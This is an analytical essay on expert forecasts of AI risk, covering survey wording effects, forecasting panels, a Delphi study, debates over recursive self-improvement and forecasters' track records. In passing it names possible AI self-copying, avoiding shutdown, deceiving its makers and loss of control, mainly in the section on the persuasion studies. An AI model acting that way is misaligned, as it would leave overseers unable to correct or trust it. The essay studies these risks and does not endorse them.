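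An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people who read "occupation" imagine a particular nurse or plumber and think of everything the job involves. An official planning for the future of work could accurately cite either date from the same survey.

The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the Institute asked for the chance as "1 in X" and gave examples, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

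Grace thinks it unlikely that the 5% in her survey means "almost zero". Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and has to give a percentage would write 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain as rounding. Many of her respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain that way. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the lightning result.

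Her argument counts against the idea that nearly all the researchers meant a negligible chance, but it doesn't show that the exact number is right. The examples in the other format may have lowered answers, but the percentage format may equally have raised them, since it encourages people to think in whole numbers. Policymakers can reasonably conclude from the survey that a large share of researchers in 2023 thought an AI catastrophe was a real possibility. The survey isn't precise enough to support a cost-benefit analysis that depends on the difference between 5% and 2%.

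### A panel that answers again and again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which produced the forecasts of health and growth in the previous section, surveys its members in regular waves. This can show whether the same people have changed their minds, which one-off surveys can't. The surveys have covered AI timelines, AI's role in research and development, security, the economy and robotics. Members give reasons for their forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute chooses mostly questions that later events can settle.

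In the panel's slow scenario for 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The moderate scenario is in between. All three describe what AI could do, not how widely people use it, so a law that kept capable robots out of hospitals would not make progress count as "slow".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which was about risk and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

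| Median expert forecast of such a catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a tiny base. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

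The experts also expected rapid progress to cause more ordinary kinds of harm. They forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. They saw a roughly one-in-four chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

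Precise questions can exclude events that seem relevant. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Most people would probably say that the government had restricted an AI model, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

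### The 23% that wasn't a probability

To get a single risk figure from Wave 9, an official has to know how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress is very unlikely, the overall risk of a catastrophe by 2100 will be closer to 2% than to 10%.

For the panel's first report, in November 2025, experts predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Institute described these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario, but panellists had not estimated those chances.

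Asking about a panel vote was sensible because no measurement will settle whether progress was "rapid". A vote gives forecasters something definite to predict and lets the Institute reward accurate answers. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be rapid, but expects a third of the panel to remain unconvinced, should answer about 67%, even though the expert's own probability is close to 100%. Another expert might think that rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and that the whole panel will agree when it votes. It isn't clear what this expert should answer, because the expected vote is close to either 100% or zero.

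After outside readers spotted the mistake, the Institute corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers therefore can't use the 23% to combine the table's two columns into one overall risk. The Institute deserves credit for fixing the mistake within weeks, but the original wording had already appeared in public summaries.

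Some readers also thought the slow scenario was far too advanced to be the lowest option, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. A co-author of the report replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Panel members could choose only the scenario closest to their view, so their answers can't show how many expected less progress than the slow scenario or more than the rapid one.

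### Catastrophe within five years

The most alarming recent results come from a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in September, October and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

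The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if nothing changed was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality, and above 5% for all 24. The experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks.

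These are means, so a few very worried experts could raise them a good deal, as in the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues write that experts disagreed most about the extremes when rating severity. For the questions about vulnerability and responsibility, they required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median to count as consensus, but they did not apply this test to severity. The finding about 18 risks is therefore an average of quite different opinions, even though people associate the method behind it with building consensus.

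The sample probably leans towards concern as well. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some of them. Specialists in a danger may also be more worried about it than other experts are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters did.

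When participants could each choose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi figures are much higher than those in Wave 9, where the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1% even with rapid progress. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines a catastrophe. In Wave 9, it has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a million deaths are enough, and so are $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

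| Survey | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Expert Survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Wave 9 | More than 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Wave 9 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
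| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years even if they stayed at their 2025 level. Not all of that crime involves AI, and the experts may have had a single event in mind. But if some of them added up losses over the whole period, they could have predicted a "catastrophe" without expecting anything most people would call one. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

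If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are connected. A minister who hears these figures may also assume, perhaps wrongly, that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain.

Suppose that 18 risks have a 10% chance each and the other six have a 5% chance each. If they are all independent, like separate rolls of dice, the chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 89%.

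If the risks overlap completely, one disaster would set off all the larger risks, and the smaller ones would occur only as part of it. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be just 10%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be a one-in-four chance that the world handles AI badly, with catastrophes happening only in that case. If each of the 18 larger risks then had a 40% chance of happening and each of the six smaller ones had a 20% chance, their overall chances would still be 10% and 5%. At least one catastrophe would be almost certain if the world handled AI badly, so the same 24 estimates are also compatible with a total chance of about 25%.

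Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the risks are likely to be correlated. Based on their results, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk.

Wave 9 offers a rough check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Any single event that met the Delphi study's thresholds for deaths or money would also meet these, and the Wave 9 question covered 20 more years. It would therefore be inconsistent to give 62% here and 89% to the larger harm by 2030. If the Wave 9 and Delphi experts think alike, the risks must overlap a great deal.

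But the two groups may not think alike. Wave 9 respondents also estimated that, if such an event does happen, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, though this is only approximate because it multiplies two medians. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to one risk alone, even though that harm is in most respects larger and has an earlier deadline. Overlap between the risks can't explain the difference, because the Delphi total can't be lower than 21.5% however much they overlap.

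The Delphi experts may have been more pessimistic. They may also have counted gradual losses or damage to democracy, which the Wave 9 question left out, and their figure is for a future in which nobody takes new precautions. The Delphi study also reported means, which would tend to be higher than medians. The comparison can't separate these explanations or show which group's forecast is better. To find out how much of the gap is due to the definition, somebody would have to ask the same experts about both thresholds, with the same deadline.

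## Why do experts disagree about where AI is heading?

Experts who argue about AI's future are often arguing about different things. Some disagree about how fast AI's capabilities will grow, and others about how quickly people and organisations will use them. They also disagree about whether safeguards will work, and about whether developers should have to show that a system is safe or critics should have to show that it is dangerous.

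An economist may expect AI models to be far more capable by 2030 but the economy to look much the same, because firms change slowly. A security specialist may doubt that models will improve much more but still worry about the ones criminals already have. Two experts may agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but want opposite policies, because one finds that risk intolerable and the other wants better evidence before restricting a useful technology.

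### AI that speeds up its own development

The main argument for expecting very fast change is that AI could take over AI research. Bengio told reporters on 1 July that AI already writes the vast majority of the code for the next generation of AI, and that companies do this with internal models nobody else can access. If AI becomes as good as the best human researchers in the field, a company could run millions of copies of it to design a better model, which would then design an even better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and computer scientists were already worrying about it in the 1950s and 1960s.

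Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent this, because the work happens inside a few companies that are keen to automate it. Hospitals and tax offices could still be using old software while the models improved several times over.

Bengio doesn't predict that it will happen. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some people in the companies think it could be 18 months or two years away, but that he was "agnostic". Other researchers think AI has reached a plateau. Bengio said there was no evidence for this, though he accepted that the companies' progress could stall the following month. He argues that the fast scenario is plausible and societies aren't prepared for it, so governments should choose policies that would work in any of the scenarios.

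Other forecasts are more definite. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to roughly 75%, based on preliminary data. At the 65% pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

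In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but added that they might not. He reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, has been giving a similar warning.

The argument's weak point is that writing code is only part of AI research. Choosing which experiments to run and waiting for computers to run them could still limit the pace of research, no matter how much of the code AI writes.

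### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

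In their view, a new capability changes little by itself. Companies have to turn it into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, all of which happens only as fast as people can adapt. Narayanan supports this with figures from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day, the technology publisher O'Reilly reported.

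That is good evidence that people ignore better tools when nobody makes them switch. It is weaker evidence of a lasting bottleneck, because a company can solve this problem by making its best model the default. A software update can't solve problems that require reorganising an institution such as a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. Faster research would produce better models, but people would still have to find uses for them. They also doubt that the research itself is close to being automated. Their list of main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They accurately describe it as "early evidence from two case studies".

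Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their latest statement, which sounds less sceptical than their reputation would suggest. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and say institutions need serious reform to cope with it. They want better evidence on several subjects, including the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They complain that many AI company leaders take AI's potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects on society.

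The two camps are closer on safeguards than one might expect, since neither relies on making the model itself safe. Bengio says there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions or laws. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. Bengio concludes that more capable models could lead to catastrophe if methods for managing the risks don't catch up. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that society needs many kinds of defence, and that the most neglected is resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover.

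The comparison with electricity works better for jobs and growth than for security, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt AI. The hackers behind November's fully automated cyberattack needed only their own tools and a target. Even if a society takes thirty years to put AI to good use, it could face harmful uses much sooner.

The writer Derek Thompson calls the original essay on AI as normal technology one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, but he also asks what happens if it's wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a middle ground between their view and that of AI 2027 is hard to find. The two sides disagree about whether the obstacle to change is human institutions, which smarter models wouldn't remove, or a shortage of intelligence, which they would.

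### Present harms against future ones

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. O'Donovan and colleagues came close to this view when they urged policymakers to work on present concerns instead of speculating about future ones, and the Umeå critics made a related complaint about the UN report.

The argument is strongest on evidence and responsibility. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake is an identifiable victim, and investigators can often find out which tool made the image and which company sold the tool. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor called such estimates "too unreliable to inform policy" in 2024, and warned that putting a number on speculation makes it look more solid than it is. Talking about what "AI" might do one day can also make people forget who is responsible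 for what companies do now.

However, an unreliable estimate could as easily be too low as too high, and there is still little evidence that one concern takes resources from the other. The disagreement is about priorities and the burden of proof, since a person could accept every scenario Bengio describes and still think governments should deal with deepfakes first.

Ressa, the UN Panel's other co-chair, treats the two as compatible. At the July launch she said the dangers "are happening now" and described years of disinformation in the Philippines. She also warned that nobody can guarantee control over the most advanced systems.

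### What happened when opponents tried to persuade each other

If experts disagreed because they did not know the other side's arguments, a long and well-organised debate should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn cash bonuses for persuading others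 and for predicting what others would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is as well as their knowledge of AI.

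The format may partly explain the disagreement. Participants who commented on the results recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous users, and some would have preferred calls. One reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

The follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, fixed some of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and held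 video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate didn't account for all of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started giving AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

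Participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would be reassured if it was no. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

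The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared more about alignment. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress made little difference to either side, though they come up often in public arguments about AI.

Several deeper differences came out as well:

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
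|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics and the worried group agreed that very capable AI was coming, and they had fairly similar views on whether it would eventually lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. They disagreed about what would happen in between. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The worried group pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there died out.

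The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. This is the clearest example of the disagreement about the burden of proof. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a partial demonstration, but it did not show everything the METR question asked about. It would be interesting to ask the same 22 people again.

Sceptics who gave low estimates of the risk weren't necessarily relaxed about policy. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

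This was a small and hand-picked group, so its medians don't represent the field.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

When a reporter asked in July why international financial institutions seemed so calm, Bengio said economists disagree among themselves, typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". If he is right, economists who agreed about the technology would mostly agree about its effects.

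*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the survey of economists that the UN Panel cites, tested this explanation. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and in each scenario.

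The economists took rapid AI progress seriously, giving it a 14% chance on average, but didn't think it would transform the economy by 2030. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid. They expected slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power to hold growth back, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey.

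A hypothetical example shows how Karger and colleagues separated the two kinds of disagreement. Anna and Ben both expect growth of 4% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it doesn't. Anna thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, so she expects 3% on average. Ben gives it a 10% chance, so he expects 2.2%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

Now suppose that both give rapid progress a 10% chance, but Anna thinks it would bring growth of 10% and Ben thinks 3%. Anna now expects 2.8% on average and Ben 2.1%. The gap between them is nearly as large as before, but this time they disagree only about how much rapid progress would affect the economy.

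Neither of them is certain, either. In the survey, the median economist thought growth in 2030 under rapid progress might be as low as 1.2% or as high as 5.5%. Karger and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution of possible outcomes and calculated how much of its variance came from each source.

| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI's progress |
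|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the workforce, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the workforce, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement about growth in 2030 is between economists picturing the same AI scenario. That is strong evidence against Bengio's explanation, and against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that the dispute "is about the AI, not about the economics".

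The figures in the last column are so small partly because these economists expect AI progress to make little difference to growth by 2030. Rapid progress raises their typical forecast by about one percentage point, so an economist who gives it a 20% chance should expect growth just over 0.1 points higher than one who gives it 7%. The same difference in probabilities would matter far more among people who thought rapid progress would bring 20% growth.

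Economists can also read the same scenario and picture different AI. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one economist could imagine a system that just qualifies while another imagines something much more powerful. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because people's written explanations described fairly similar technology.

The problem is probably bigger for the 2050 forecasts. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so economists who agree about 2030 may have different ideas about how AI will develop over the next twenty years. The calculation counts those differences as disagreement about AI's effects. This could be one reason why disagreement within scenarios makes up much more of the spread in workforce forecasts for 2050 than for 2030.

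Bengio's explanation may therefore be partly right about the long run, but it does not explain disagreement about 2030 well. Another impressive test score is unlikely to change a sceptical economist's forecast much. Better data on how firms use AI, and what happens to their output and staff afterwards, would probably help more.

### Who has been right so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. AI did better than nearly everyone expected.

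| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer on AI, but across all 38 questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect more change in general, which would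 have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

The individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued existing trends, but the median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

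Newer forecasts haven't been much more accurate. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven points.

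Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

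Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027.

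He gives two plausible reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly expected it to return partly to the older, slower trend. He also assumed that test scores rise by a fixed number of points, but the same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% may take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them are about AI's test results, which are easier to check than its usefulness at work. He predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but now thinks this may be too high. AI 2027 underestimated revenue, even though progress in general has been slower than it predicted. It forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

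Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026. This fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is only weak evidence against people who expect self-improving AI, because they think the upheaval will come after AI research has been automated.

### What a good record means for long-term risk

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament disagreed about long-term risk, so officials can't simply listen to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

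Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods. The groups were so similar in accuracy that comparing them shows little, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Someone good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into whether an AI system would deceive its makers. But for now, officials can't dismiss the worried experts on the grounds that superforecasters have better records in other fields, or dismiss the superforecasters on the grounds that they underestimated AI progress.

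The record can still change a risk estimate indirectly. In Wave 9 of the expert panel, the median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If an expert accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only those two scenarios, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. An expert who has repeatedly underestimated AI has a good reason to consider rapid progress more likely.

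It wouldn't bring the two sides of the 2023 study together, though. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Learning that such AI will come sooner might worry them more, but they still wouldn't know whether it will have dangerous goals or whether people will respond in time.

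Many of the remaining questions from both studies will be settled in 2030. For example, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how much to trust a group's forecasts about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

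## How is disagreement presented to readers who are not specialists?

Most officials never follow arguments between AI experts directly. They rely on summaries to learn that a dispute exists, how wide it is and what it is about. The two AI assessments indicate disagreement through disclaimers, passages on missing evidence, and words like "may" and "likely". Surveys show it as a range of numbers. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives certain words a fixed meaning, so "likely" always means the same range of probabilities.

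### Disclaimers, evidence gaps and ranges

The UN report deals with disagreement among the Panel's 40 members mostly through a disclaimer near the front. The Panel calls the text a broad consensus and writes that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). Readers learn that some members may reject some sentences, but not which ones. The disclaimer would read the same whether two members doubted a figure about farming or a third of the Panel doubted the passages on loss of control.

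Bengio and colleagues write that contributors to the Safety Report "differ on some points", which understates the disagreement. The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology.

Each section of the Safety Report has a passage on evidence gaps, close to the claims it qualifies. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers lack detailed accounts of how it might happen, and that nobody knows how capable a model has to be before governments should require precautions. On jobs, they explain that most studies estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI because data on who uses it are scarce. A labour ministry could respond by asking its statistics office to collect those data. The UN Panel's list of unsettled areas is on page 45, long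 after most of the claims it qualifies.

Experts disagree when they have seen much the same evidence but reached different conclusions, whereas an evidence gap is something nobody knows. The Safety Report's section on jobs covers both. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, and others expect much lower wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people can. Officials who know the reason for a disagreement can look for evidence about it, which they can't do if they are told only that "experts disagree".

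The coverage of loss of control is less helpful. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes three groups of experts: some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because the harm could be so severe. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, with no separate group for experts who think loss of control is likely. This may reflect a change in expert opinion or just a shorter summary. Neither edition estimates how many experts belong to each group, so readers can't tell whether "some" means a handful of people or nearly half the field.

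Surveys can show how much experts disagree, but reporting only the range of answers can mislead readers. The 59 AI safety leaders who answered a poll in February 2026 gave estimates of existential risk from 5% to 95%. Two people could have set both ends of that range while the other 57 agreed closely. The range containing the middle half of the answers would be more informative, and showing all 59 would be better still. Officials would still have to look elsewhere for the respondents' reasons.

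### Words with fixed meanings

Calibrated language means using set words for levels of probability or confidence. The IPCC has used it for many years, and its scale for probability is roughly as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
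| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also has a scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Its scientists choose a level based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Confidence is different from probability, because a scientist can have high confidence that something is very unlikely, just as most people are confident that a lottery ticket is unlikely to win.

Neither the UN report nor the Safety Report's introduction defines a scale that assigns probabilities to words like "likely". When Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", an official used to climate reports may assume a probability of at least 66%, but nothing in the introduction supports that reading. They also call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. At most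 one of these outcomes can have a probability above 50%, so "plausible" evidently covers quite different odds. The UN Panel's warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" would be true whether the probability was 1% or 90%.

Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University critics, want the UN Panel to adopt calibrated language. This would help most with well-supported claims. The Panel would presumably assign high confidence to the harm from sexual deepfakes and lower confidence to the link between flattering chatbots and severe mental health incidents. Both now appear in the same paragraph of the report's executive summary, with little to show a hurried reader which has better evidence.

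A shared vocabulary would help less with loss of control. Evidence is limited and agreement is low, so any estimate would get low confidence. A minister might well hear "low confidence" as "don't worry", although it only means that the experts can't vouch for the estimate. Experts would find it even harder to agree on a probability word, because those choosing between "very unlikely" and "likely" disagree about the risk itself.

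### How readers take such words

Readers can misinterpret a word even when a report defines it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports and judge what probability each one expressed. The volunteers tended to read the words as less extreme than the IPCC meant, putting "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%. The problem persisted even when people could consult the IPCC's definitions.

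Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study that covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when a number appeared beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Either AI report could easily make this change.

Readers' tendency to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than intended matters a lot for rare disasters. If a panel called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 10%, many readers might imagine 20% or 30%. A panel trying to reassure people could alarm them instead. For a harmful outcome the panel considered very likely, the same tendency would make readers too relaxed.

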